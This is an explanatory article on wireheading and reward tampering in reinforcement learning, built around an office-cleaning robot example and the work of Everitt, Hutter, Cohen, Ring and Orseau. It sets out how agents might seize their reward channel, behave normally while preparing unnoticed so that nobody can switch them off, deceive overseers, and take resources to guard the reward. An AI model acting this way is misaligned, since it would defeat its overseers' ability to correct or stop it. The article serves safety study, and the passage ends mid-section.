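# Wireheading: Why an Agent Might Seize Its Own Reward, and Why Some People Avoid Pleasure for Fear of It

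## What wireheading means

Wireheading means stimulating a reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal is supposed to track. In the literal case, a person or an animal gets pleasure from an electric current through an electrode in the brain, without food, company or success. AI researchers use the word for an artificial agent that takes control of the number it receives as reward and neglects its task.

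Wireheading raises two questions. The first is when an artificial agent would wirehead, which mathematics and training experiments can help answer. The second is what wireheading implies for a person choosing among pleasures, some of which resemble the electrode. That question requires neuroscience and some philosophy, and it has practical consequences for people who avoid certain pleasures for fear of wireheading.

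### The origin of the word

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the idea of wireheading to James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 experiments, in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

The name came from science fiction. Larry Niven's novella "The Organleggers" appeared in the January 1969 issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction* and has since been titled "Death by Ecstasy," according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025). A detective finds an old friend dead in an armchair, starved and grinning. In the opening pages, a cord runs from a wall socket to a small black cylinder sticking out of the dead man's head (AbeBooks' excerpt from *Death by Ecstasy*). Niven calls the device a droud and its user a current addict.

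Niven described the addict in 1969, but the word "wirehead" may be slightly newer. In the Straight Dope message board thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, one reader browsed the 1969 story and found "current addiction" but not "wirehead", which does appear in Niven's "The Defenseless Dead" (1973). Another reader remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959), but nobody in the thread checked the book.

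### Reinforcement learning, with a cleaning robot

Most technical writing on wireheading concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does instead of showing it the right answer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the hazards of this method with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any messes, it might close its eyes instead of cleaning.

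The robot is the *agent*. At each time step it receives an *observation*, here the reading from its dirt sensor, and takes an *action*, which can be driving, vacuuming, or putting a cap over the sensor. The action changes the *state* of the environment, which is the actual condition of the office, including dirt the robot can't detect. A program then computes the *reward*, a single number, and passes it to the robot. Suppose the reward is 1 at each step when the sensor registers no dirt, and 0 otherwise.

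A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Comparing policies takes a total over time, and that total is the *return*:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward after the first step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the office has ten patches of dirt, and the robot needs one step to clean each patch. If it cleans, it gets no reward for nine steps and 1 at every step after that, for a return of $0.9^9/(1-0.9)$, or about 3.9. If it caps the sensor on the first step, it gets 1 at every step from the start, for a return of 10.

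A *value function* is the agent's learned estimate of the return still to come from a given state or action. Under the cleaning policy, the true return is about 3.9 at the start and about 6.6 after the agent has vacuumed five patches, because the remaining rewards are closer. An agent with a good value function can therefore recognise vacuuming a patch as progress even though the reward for that step was 0. During training, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions with higher returns.

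### A reward received and a utility over outcomes

The robot's designer wanted a clean floor, but the program rewards a clean reading. Africa and Ting call the first the intended reward, which depends on the true state, and the second the implemented reward, which depends only on the observation. The difference does little harm as long as the robot can change the reading only by changing the floor, but the cap lets it change the reading while leaving the floor as it is.

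An agent need not work from a received signal at all. It could instead have a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome in the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the two designs side by side for an agent that makes a single choice. Write $p_a(s)$ for the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $\bar r(s)$ for the average reward it expects to receive in that state. The reinforcement learner picks the action with the highest

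$$\sum_{s} p_a(s)\,\bar r(s)$$

and the utility agent, with utility $u(s)$ for each state, picks the action with the highest

$$\sum_{s} p_a(s)\,u(s).$$

Suppose the robot estimates that a round of vacuuming leaves the floor spotless nine times in ten, and that capping the sensor always produces a clean reading. For the reinforcement learner, the expected reward is 0.9 for vacuuming and 1 for capping. A utility agent with the same estimates, and with utility 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, also assigns 0.9 to vacuuming. But it assigns 0 to capping, because the floor under the sensor is still dirty and the reading doesn't count toward its utility. The two agents rank the options differently, even though they agree on the facts, because the first adds up reward from the sensor reading while the second adds up utility from the state of the floor.

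However, somebody has to write $u$ in terms of the agent's internal representation of the office, which is much harder than handing out rewards. Everitt and Hutter also note that the contrast between the two agents mirrors an older debate about people. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would supply the most pleasant delusions and cut its user off from the real world. Their reinforcement learner would enter the machine, but their utility agent would not.

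### Rival definitions, tried on the robot

Nobody disputes that something has gone wrong with the capped sensor. Definitions of wireheading differ over which other failures belong with it.

The broadest definition is based on *counterfeit utility*. An agent can't compute its true goals directly, so it evaluates a substitute using its own model of the world. It wireheads when it systematically exploits a discrepancy between the substitute and the true goals. The cap qualifies because the substitute (no dirt in view) scores perfectly while the floor stays filthy. So does a lot of other behavior. A robot rewarded for each mess it removes can tip out its dust bag and vacuum the floor again. If it is rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses, on the theory that busy cleaners use more, it can pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues worried about the bleach, and about a robot that makes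 work for itself, but didn't call either one wireheading.

*Defining AI wireheading* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) objects that this is far too general, because it covers nearly every instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. It is also unclear whose utility is the true one. A person's pleasures can work against her goals, but the robot has only the reward that its program computes, so the "true" goal has to be the designer's. Armstrong accepts that this applies to his own definition too. If the designers cared only about the reading, a robot with a capped sensor would be doing its job.

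His narrower proposal is that an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates some *narrow measurement channel* meant to measure the goal, so that the channel no longer does so. He considers an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set the reward, takes over the barometers or builds a small pressurized dome around each one. Flooding the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would fail its makers badly, but it wouldn't be wireheading, because the intervention is as large as the thing they wanted to change.

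Armstrong admits that the boundary is blurry. If the domes grow until they merge into one around the planet, a clear case of wireheading gradually becomes a clear non-case. The office example has a similar progression, from a cap on the lens to a mat over each patch of dirt to a new carpet over the entire dirty floor. A commenter replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead a machine to build the medium-sized domes. If so, the blurry boundary is less of a practical worry, though someone still has to judge what counts as narrow.

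A third usage limits the word to tampering with the *reward channel*, the machinery that turns the state of the world into a number and delivers it. Africa and Ting define this mathematically. An action is task-focused if it influences the observation only by changing the state. Vacuuming is task-focused because it changes the observation only by cleaning the floor. Any action that influences the observation directly is wireheading.

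This is precise, but it depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the state includes the cap as well as the dirt, putting the cap on is just another change of state and counts as task-focused. Everitt and Hutter include the corruption in the state but mark it with a separate function that maps the true reward to the received one. That function leaves the reward unchanged in an uncorrupted state, but returns 1 when the cap is on, whatever the floor looks like.

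| What the robot does | Counterfeit utility | Narrow measurement | Reward channel only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the program that computes its reward | yes | yes | yes |
| Caps its dirt sensor | yes | yes | yes, if the sensor is part of the channel |
| Pours bleach away, with reward for bleach used | yes | probably | no |
| Spills dirt to vacuum it up again, with reward per mess | yes | doubtful | no |
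| Carpets over the whole dirty floor | yes | no | no |

Armstrong's wording seems to cover the bleach case, because bleach use was a narrow stand-in for cleaning. The case is awkward, though, because the robot hasn't touched its meter, which measures bleach use quite accurately. The spilled dirt resembles his example of a game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles to hit the same targets forever instead of finishing the race. He thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because hitting targets is most of what there is to do in that game, but says the same circling would look more like wireheading in a richer game.

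In all of these definitions, the agent wireheads itself. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, also counts an agent as wireheaded when something else raises its counter, so another person could wirehead the robot with a roll of tape. The site also describes a related use of the term for humans, in which a powerful AI with the goal of making people happy might give them large doses of heroin.

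### Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading

*Reward hacking* is the wider term. Amodei and colleagues use it for any case where an agent finds an easy solution that formally maximizes the objective but perverts its intent, and they describe it as a generalization of wireheading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition, in which a proxy for a true reward is unhackable if raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the expected return on the true reward. The robot's proxy is hackable, since switching from vacuuming to the cap raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The paper shows that almost all proxies are hackable in this sense. Over the set of all randomized policies, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two is constant, and a constant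 reward gives a robot no reason to prefer any action over another.

That result concerns whether reward hacking is possible, whatever the method. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking by method. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards, as with the spilled dirt. In *reward tampering*, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, makes a similar distinction between "farming", in which an agent drops a key and picks it up again because each pick-up earns reward, and "wireheading", in which it presses a button to reset the needs on which its reward depends.

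Authors differ on whether wireheading is just another name for reward tampering. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, uses the word only for rewriting the source code of the reward function. It would class a capped sensor as input tampering, and a robot that manipulated the people who rate its work as feedback tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), uses the word mainly for tampering with the function's code and output. Three years earlier, Everitt and Hutter had used it for a chess program that alters its own sensors, and *AIXIjs* (2017) also includes control of the sensors, so the robot with the capped sensor would count as a wireheader under these broader uses. Metoyer's button also acts on the input to the reward function and leaves the function unchanged.

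Africa and Ting think the two problems need different fixes, though one commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that the distinction was worth making, arguing that the fix for any bad measure is a reward that matches the real goal. The robot example supports Africa and Ting. A designer can stop the robot from spilling dirt by changing the reward, for instance by adding a penalty for each new mess. But even with a perfect formula for a clean office, the robot would still have to compute the reward from a sensor, and it could still reach the cap.

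## Why a reward maximiser would take control of its reward

The office robot can reach the cap, but it might never pick the cap up if all it had was a habit of vacuuming. The argument for expecting tampering applies to a *reward maximiser*, an agent that works out which course of action brings the highest expected return and then takes it. Researchers disagree about whether training produces agents like that, but in the simplest setting a few lines of algebra are enough to work out what one would do.

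### The dominance lemma

Africa and Ting give the answer as a lemma. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and they make three assumptions:

1. Some tampering action brings an expected reward of 1, whatever state the world is in.
2. No task-focused action brings an expected reward above a fixed limit, $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
3. The agent can take the tampering action in every state.

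It follows that tampering is worth strictly more than any task-focused action, in every state and for every discount factor below 1.

To try this on the robot, suppose that people keep walking in with muddy shoes, so that even the best vacuuming brings an expected reward of at most 0.8 per step. The tampering action is to hold a cap over the sensor for one step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A robot that does this at every step collects 1 each time, for a return of

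$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=10.$$

No policy can beat that, because no reward is higher than 1. Now let the robot vacuum for one step and afterwards do whatever pays best. The vacuuming brings at most 0.8. Everything after it is worth at most 10 as seen from the next step, and therefore at most 9 as seen from now. The total is at most

$$r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=0.8+9=9.8.$$

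The first figure exceeds the second by $1-r_{\text{task}}=0.2$, which completes the proof. A robot that vacuums forever gets an even lower return, at most $0.8/(1-0.9)=8$.

The discount factor drops out of the difference, so even a robot that counts only the next reward ($\gamma=0$) prefers the cap by 0.2. Raising the reward for cleaning doesn't help much either. If vacuuming brought 0.99 per step, the gap would shrink to 0.01, but a maximiser chooses the larger reward however small the gap.

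The proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the result. The second assumption fails in the earlier ten-patch office, where the cap could not increase the reward once the floor was clean. The other two mean that tampering takes no effort and is permanent. Suppose the cap is in a cupboard, and the robot earns nothing while it fetches it. If that takes two steps, tampering is worth $0.9^2\times 10$, or 8.1, which still beats 8 for steady work. If it takes three, tampering is worth only 7.3. But at $\gamma=0.99$, steady work is worth 80 and immediate tampering 100, so the robot would spend up to 22 steps getting the cap. Patience therefore matters when tampering takes effort, and it makes the cap more attractive.

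The lemma also identifies the best policy but does not show that a learner would find it. Africa and Ting looked for that behavior in two small language models that graded their own work.

### The delusion box

Reward maximisers may not be the only agents with this problem. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) examines which of four kinds of agent would deceive themselves if given the chance.

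All four are variants of AIXI, an idealised learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and plans for the best expected result. No real computer could run it, but it is useful for this kind of argument because its failures can't be blamed on poor reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to the LessWrong entry *Delusion Box*.

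The delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the agent's action has two parts. One part goes out to the environment in the ordinary way, like the robot's command to vacuum. The other part is a program, $d$, which the box applies to whatever the environment sends back. If the environment sends the observation $o^e$, the agent receives

$$o=d(o^e).$$

At first $d$ changes nothing. The agent isn't told that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to give the box a high probability. Everitt and Hutter later borrowed the device for the function in their own model that maps true reward to received reward.

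The *reward-seeking* agent finds its reward inside its observations, so it programs the box to replace that part with a constant 1. Ring and Orseau work out how sure it needs to be first. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, since it brings 1 if the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full 1 every time. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

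$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work pays 0.8 on average, the agent has to be about 83% sure. If work pays 0.2, 56% is enough.

Ring and Orseau's *goal-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1 only once, when it reaches its goal, and prefers to get there sooner. Unlike the utility agent of the previous section, which left the cap alone, it judges only from its observations whether it has reached the goal. It can therefore program the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. Each step of delay halves the value of the goal, so the agent doesn't need much confidence in the box to try this. If real success takes ten steps and the fake takes three, a probability above $2^{-7}$, less than 1%, is enough.

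The *prediction-seeking* agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated, so the agent makes mistakes. Once it believes the box exists, it programs the box to produce a perfectly predictable sequence of observations and no longer needs to observe the real world.

The *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it looks for observations it couldn't have predicted. It learns nothing about the environment behind the box from an observation it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it won't consistently use the box, and suggest that this agent may be the best design for a general AI.

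Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments," and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. The reward-seeking case is the most secure, because it needs little more than the fact that 1 is greater than $\bar r$. The recommendation of the knowledge-seeker is less convincing. *Model-based Utility Functions* objects that its utility and discounting are very specialised, whereas people want to build agents for many purposes. A knowledge-seeking robot would be interested in the office dirt only while it could learn from it. Other designs calculate utility from a model of the world, in an attempt to make the agent refuse the box while keeping an ordinary goal.

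Ring and Orseau also compare the reward-seeker with a human drug user, and conclude that the reward-seeker is better off. It has to overwrite only its reward, so its other observations can pass through the box unchanged and it can see and reason as well as before. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the world. An agent that still sees the world can respond to threats, which matters for whether a wireheaded machine would be harmless.

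### Two explanations of the same reward

The lemma assumes the agent knows that tampering would increase its reward, and Ring and Orseau assume the agent has learned of the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an advanced agent would gain this knowledge through its ordinary efforts to learn what produces reward.

Their example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, and a program reads the digits in the image and gives the agent the result as its reward. The displayed number is correct by stipulation, so no failure can be due to the designers choosing a bad measure.

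The agent doesn't come with a model of the world, so it has to work out what its reward depends on. Cohen describes two possible explanations in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the *distal* explanation, reward equals the number the box displays. In the *proximal* explanation, reward equals the number the camera captures. There are others, such as the number that travels down the wire after the program has read the digits. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both the distal and proximal explanations fit every reward the agent has received, so more data of the same kind can't show which is correct.

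The agent can test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.4 and the paper reads 0.9, the agent receives 0.9, so the distal explanation, that the reward is the number on the box, is false. No experiment could come out the other way, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and colleagues make the point more generally. When the designers send a large reward to tell the agent that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute that.

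Whether the agent would run the experiment depends on how much future reward is at stake and how likely it thinks each explanation is. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left, earns 0.8 per step by honest work, and considers the two explanations equally likely. It would lose at most one step's reward by running the test, and would have an even chance of learning how to earn an extra 0.2 on each of the remaining 999 steps, so the expected gain is about 100. Cohen contrasts this with an agent that has no reason to test because it cares about only five more rewards and finds one explanation a billion times likelier than the other.

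The interviewers suggested running the paper trick during training and marking those rewards as mistakes. Cohen answered that the marking also needs a signal, such as a button the designers press. The proximal explanation then becomes slightly longer, with reward equal to what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He left open whether enough such changes could make the proximal explanation too complicated for the agent ever to consider, and said he'd like people to find out.

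The full conclusion, that such an agent would be catastrophic, depends on six assumptions. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* ("X-risk" means existential risk), Cohen considers how each could fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a human does | Tasks such as chess, where an agent can collect reward just by trying to win |
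| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth | Agents designed for pessimism, or held close to imitating people |
| It has no large built-in bias against the proximal explanation | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards |
| Testing the two explanations costs little | Agents that plan only a short way ahead, or that have stopped learning |
| If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the training episode ends |
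| A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | Cohen sees very little room for failure here |

The chess example shows why the third assumption is needed. "I get reward when I win" is a very simple description of a chess program's experience. The proximal explanation has to include a planet, a computer on it, and a memory cell that records who won, which is so complicated that a rational agent would ignore it. But an agent that works in the real world has to know about computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal explanation adds little complexity.

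Cohen defends the first assumption with another game example, in which an agent is repeatedly given an unfamiliar video game to play 50 times. The agent can't do well unless it tries early on to work out what earns reward in each game. This argument is plausible for agents that have to learn new tasks as they go, but weaker for an agent that does one familiar job, which may never need to work that out.

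Cohen has tried hardest to break the second assumption. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) develops an idealised learner that trains with the help of a mentor and expects the worst of unfamiliar events. Cohen proves that, for any new event the mentor would never cause, a sufficiently pessimistic learner would probably avoid causing it. If the mentor never puts paper in front of the camera, the learner probably won't either. Cohen claims that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would produce agents that satisfy the assumptions unless somebody deliberately prevented it, so the argument doesn't prove that every advanced learner tampers.

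In an essay entered for a forecasting prize, Cohen also estimated how likely an existential catastrophe is if somebody deploys human-level AI by 2070. He adds up the routes to survival, using odds he describes as deliberately optimistic, and gets a 61% chance of survival. Most of that comes from laws or other human efforts to stop dangerous agents. Only 10 percentage points come from the chance that the assumptions fail in every dangerous agent that careless developers run. These are one person's estimates, and the argument doesn't depend on them, but they show that Cohen considers the assumptions likely rather than certain.

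### Would a wireheaded agent be harmless?

Niven's addict starves in his armchair without hurting anybody else, and one might expect a wireheaded machine to be equally harmless. Once its reward is at the maximum, it has nothing further to gain, so it should stop working and leave its owners with a useless but safe robot. On this view, wireheading could even be a safeguard, since a system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to find an easier way to satisfy itself.

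Cohen and Hutter reach the opposite conclusion in an article republished by The Decoder. An agent that wants its camera to record a 1 can always do more to ensure that it keeps recording a 1. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could all damage the camera, and using more energy can always reduce the risk. The agent would therefore compete with people for all available energy to fortify its camera, and if it won, they would have none left to live on.

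One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested that an agent able to build a defence against comets could also edit its own code, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. If it is easier, we should expect the agent to do it first.

Cohen replied that the agent would judge a change to its code by the goal it has before the change. If that goal is to maximise the number the camera sees, changing its code doesn't count as success. If the goal is a high value in some memory cell, the agent can set the cell to its maximum today, but it can foresee that somebody will shut it down tomorrow. If the agent only hacked itself and left the people around it in control, he said, "under no model would that be good enough."

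The dominance lemma can't settle this dispute, because its third assumption guarantees that nobody ever takes the cap away. Suppose instead that, after each step with the cap on, there is a 2% chance that somebody notices and switches the robot off for good. With $\gamma=0.9$, capping the sensor is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-0.9\times 0.98}\approx 8.5,$$

which still beats 8 for honest work. For a far-sighted robot with $\gamma=0.999$, honest work is worth 800 and the cap only about 48, because the robot can expect to last about fifty steps. It keeps vacuuming. But now suppose that it can use 100 steps of normal work to prepare, unnoticed, so that afterwards nobody can switch it off. Preparing first and putting the cap on later is worth about 981. During those 100 steps its behavior looks exactly like that of a robot that will never tamper.

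*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about much more capable systems. The mere possibility of future tampering gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now. If the reward available after a takeover is large enough, the agent may pursue ordinary reward beforehand only to avoid suspicion.

Ring and Orseau had formalised the link between tampering and self-preservation. They let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and consider a special case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives a reward of 0. The original agent, with its delusion box, receives 1 at every step while its code survives. The best reward-seeker therefore behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive. The goal-seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest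 it could get by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

An agent could also try to survive by avoiding risks instead of taking control, however, and such an agent could be quite timid. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action. After a while the agent never tries that action again, even if the danger has gone. Cohen's fortress requires an agent that removes threats instead of avoiding them and has the power to do so, which is why his argument needs its last two assumptions.

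Which view is right depends on facts about the agent, starting with how far ahead it looks. A robot with $\gamma=0$ will still put the cap on, since the lemma holds for it too, but it gains nothing by guarding the cap, because it gives no weight to later steps. It would be inert, as the harmless view predicts. The case for danger concerns agents with long horizons.

It also matters whether the agent keeps planning after it tampers. The reward-seeker with a delusion box can still see a person walking towards the off switch. An agent that had damaged its own ability to plan, perhaps by editing its code clumsily, might do nothing. Cohen's answer to the interviewer gives a reason why a competent planner wouldn't choose to damage itself this way, but it doesn't rule out a less competent one doing so by accident.

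Finally, a lot depends on whether anything makes the agent stop at "good enough". Cohen's agent would act to reduce its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, because only the reward matters to it. People find effort unpleasant and would give up long before that. Cohen said it is unclear how to build the same reluctance into an agent. Subtracting a penalty for energy use from the reward wouldn't be enough on its own, since an agent that controlled the final reward could cancel the penalty too. A limit would have to come from somewhere else, such as the way the agent plans.

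## Where the reward process can be tampered with, and how each point can be protected

The cap is only one way for the office robot to get a reward of 1. A chain of equipment and people connects the dirt on the floor to the number that trains the robot, and all of it is in the same building as the robot.

Producing and using a reward takes several steps. Light from the dirty floor passes through a lens, and a camera turns it into an image. A program called the reward function computes a number from the image. A memory cell holds the number until the learning algorithm uses it to adjust the policy. Since few people get a reward function right the first time, an office manager inspects the floor now and then and corrects the program.

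Everitt and colleagues classify tampering by which part of the chain it changes. *Input tampering* distorts the information the reward function receives. The cap does this, and so would a self-driving car that stopped driving after exploiting a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. *Reward function tampering* changes the program or its output. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, so a capable agent might use it to set its score directly. *Feedback tampering* interferes with how people train or correct the program. The robot could forge an update from its manufacturer, or keep away from the manager so that a mistaken reward function stays in place. The 2021 version of the paper counts feedback tampering as a kind of reward function tampering, since both leave the agent with the wrong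 function, but some protections apply only to the feedback.

For Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers when it breaks a condition that the designers were relying on, for example that the robot doesn't dodge the manager. Some changes to the chain break no such condition and so aren't tampering, such as when the manager rewrites the program or the robot turns its camera to another corner. Even an observer who knew every movement of the robot couldn't tell whether it had tampered without knowing those conditions.

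The simplest protection is to put the reward process out of the agent's reach. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) thought many uses of reinforcement learning at the time already did this, because a simulated game keeps its reward channel outside the game world and a laboratory robot often works in a separate area from the computers that score it. This is harder when the agent needs feedback from the people it interacts with. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep up with more capable agents, so they look for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering.

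### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Everitt and colleagues check a design by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, which maps what can affect what in a decision. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for anything else. A solid arrow means one item may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it decides.

In the robot's diagram, one path of arrows runs from its action to the floor, then to the image, and then to the reward. Another runs from the action to the lens, then to the image and the reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path from one of its decisions to a reward. The designer wanted the floor to be on such a path, but the lens is on one too. The robot could also splash paint on the ceiling, but it has no reason to, because no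 path leads from the ceiling to the reward.

Some items affect the reward only through the agent's later actions. For example, a floor plan of the office affects the robot's reward only by helping it decide where to drive, so the robot's only reason to alter the plan is to make it more informative.

An arrow in a diagram means only that an effect is possible, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. It can rule one out only if no arrow is missing. For example, if other parties can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent might rewrite the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The diagram won't show this possibility unless it has an arrow from the reward function to the state of the world, which includes those parties.

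Everitt and colleagues apply the method to a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. At each step the reward is

$$R = w_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + w_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the weights should be 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. A user stands on one square of the grid, and when the agent visits her, both weights change to their intended values. But the agent can also switch either weight between −1 and 1 by stepping on that weight's square.

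The best policy for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to set both weights to 1 and then collect rocks and diamonds alike. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the weights to the reward. The user gains nothing from that path because she cares about the diamonds, not the weights.

One way to remove the path is to have the agent judge future states by the reward function it has now. Another is to have it pursue a target that its actions can't change, which Stuart Armstrong and co-authors call *uninfluenceable* learning. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of this second approach.

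In *direct learning*, the agent treats what the user wants as an unknown fact and her corrections as evidence about it. On the grid, this agent visits the user as soon as possible to learn what to collect, provided it knows that her update is trustworthy. However, the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how corrections relate to it, and the designer has to specify that relation in advance. If the specification leaves out the possibility of tampered corrections, the agent will treat them as genuine. The agent can also go too far in seeking information, for example by forcefully interrogating the user about her preferences.

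The *counterfactual* version uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to her and staying there. The agent predicts that function and optimises it. Manipulating the real user is pointless because the target depends on a hypothetical user who was never manipulated. The designer no longer has to specify how corrections relate to preferences, but the agent needs a good causal model of the user. The agent may also ignore sensible instructions. For example, if the office robot knocks over a vase and the manager adds a rule about vases, the robot may disregard the rule because the manager would never have added it if the robot had stayed still.

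### Six points of attack in a partially embedded agent

AIXI, the idealised learner in the delusion-box arguments, stands outside its environment and affects it only through its actions. A real agent is *embedded*, meaning that its hardware, code and reward process are parts of the world it acts on. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) move AIXI's parts into the environment a few at a time. At each step they use diagrams to work out what the agent then has a reason to change, and they find six such points in all.

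| What the agent changes | What the office robot would do | When it pays | Shown in a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the memory cell that holds the reward | Whenever the cell is in reach | yes |
| Reward function | Rewrite the program so that every state earns 1 | Whenever the program is in reach | yes |
| Observation | Replace the incoming images with pictures of a clean floor | If the reward depends on observations | yes |
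| Observation function | Alter the camera so that any floor looks clean | If the reward depends on observations | yes |
| Belief | Edit its stored estimate of how clean the floor is | If the reward depends on beliefs | no |
| Belief-updating rule | Count every image as evidence of a clean floor | If the reward depends on beliefs | no |

The third column shows why protecting one point can expose another. The robot can gain by faking camera images because its reward has to come from observations, not directly from the true state of the floor. The designer could instead reward the robot for what it believes about the floor, since covering its camera shouldn't convince it that the dirt has gone. But a robot that can edit its own memory might then edit the belief. Majha and colleagues leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability would have any reason or opportunity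 to do this.

Their simulations extend a demonstration in *AIXIjs*, a program that runs approximations of AIXI in a web browser. In the original, an agent searches a maze for a hidden reward dispenser. The maze also contains a blue tile that, once visited, replaces every later reward with the largest integer that JavaScript handles safely, about $10^{16}$. Because the agent plans six steps ahead, it looks for the dispenser until the blue tile is within six steps, then heads straight for the tile. Afterwards it stops trying to do anything useful.

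Majha and colleagues built three more tiles. One rewrites the reward function, one replaces the observations, and one rewrites the observation function so that every place appears to contain reward. The agent wireheaded with all three, as the diagrams predicted. Agents with less computing power sometimes failed to wirehead, but those with a long enough planning horizon did so consistently. This is weak evidence about real systems, because the agents knew the layout of the maze from the start, except for the dispenser. The demonstrations show that a good planner uses a shortcut it knows about, but they don't test whether it can discover one, which is harder.

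Everitt and colleagues use a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid to illustrate input tampering. The agent and the reward function receive a view of only the four squares above and to the right of the agent, and the reward depends on the number of diamonds in the goal area in the latest view. The agent can visit a certain square to add a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares of the view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

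In theory, a *history-based* reward function solves this problem. It takes as input everything the agent has seen and done, so it can reward the agent only while the agent follows the right course, which on this grid is one step up, then steps to the right, and then stopping. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But a designer who knew that policy could program it directly, without reinforcement learning. A useful function would have to identify success by routes that nobody had listed, using observations that the agent can influence.

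A simpler deterrent is to have the agent and the reward function share one camera, so a robot that tapes over the lens has trouble finding its way around. If the reward function has its own camera, the robot can cover that camera and still see.

### Observed reward and true reward

The diagrams require a designer who knows which links the agent can reach. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, start from a less comfortable position, in which some of the rewards may be wrong and the agent doesn't know which. They write $\dot r$ for the true reward in a state and $\hat r$ for the reward that the agent observes there. A corruption function, of the kind already used to describe the capped sensor, connects the two in each state $s$:

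$$\hat r = C_s(\dot r).$$

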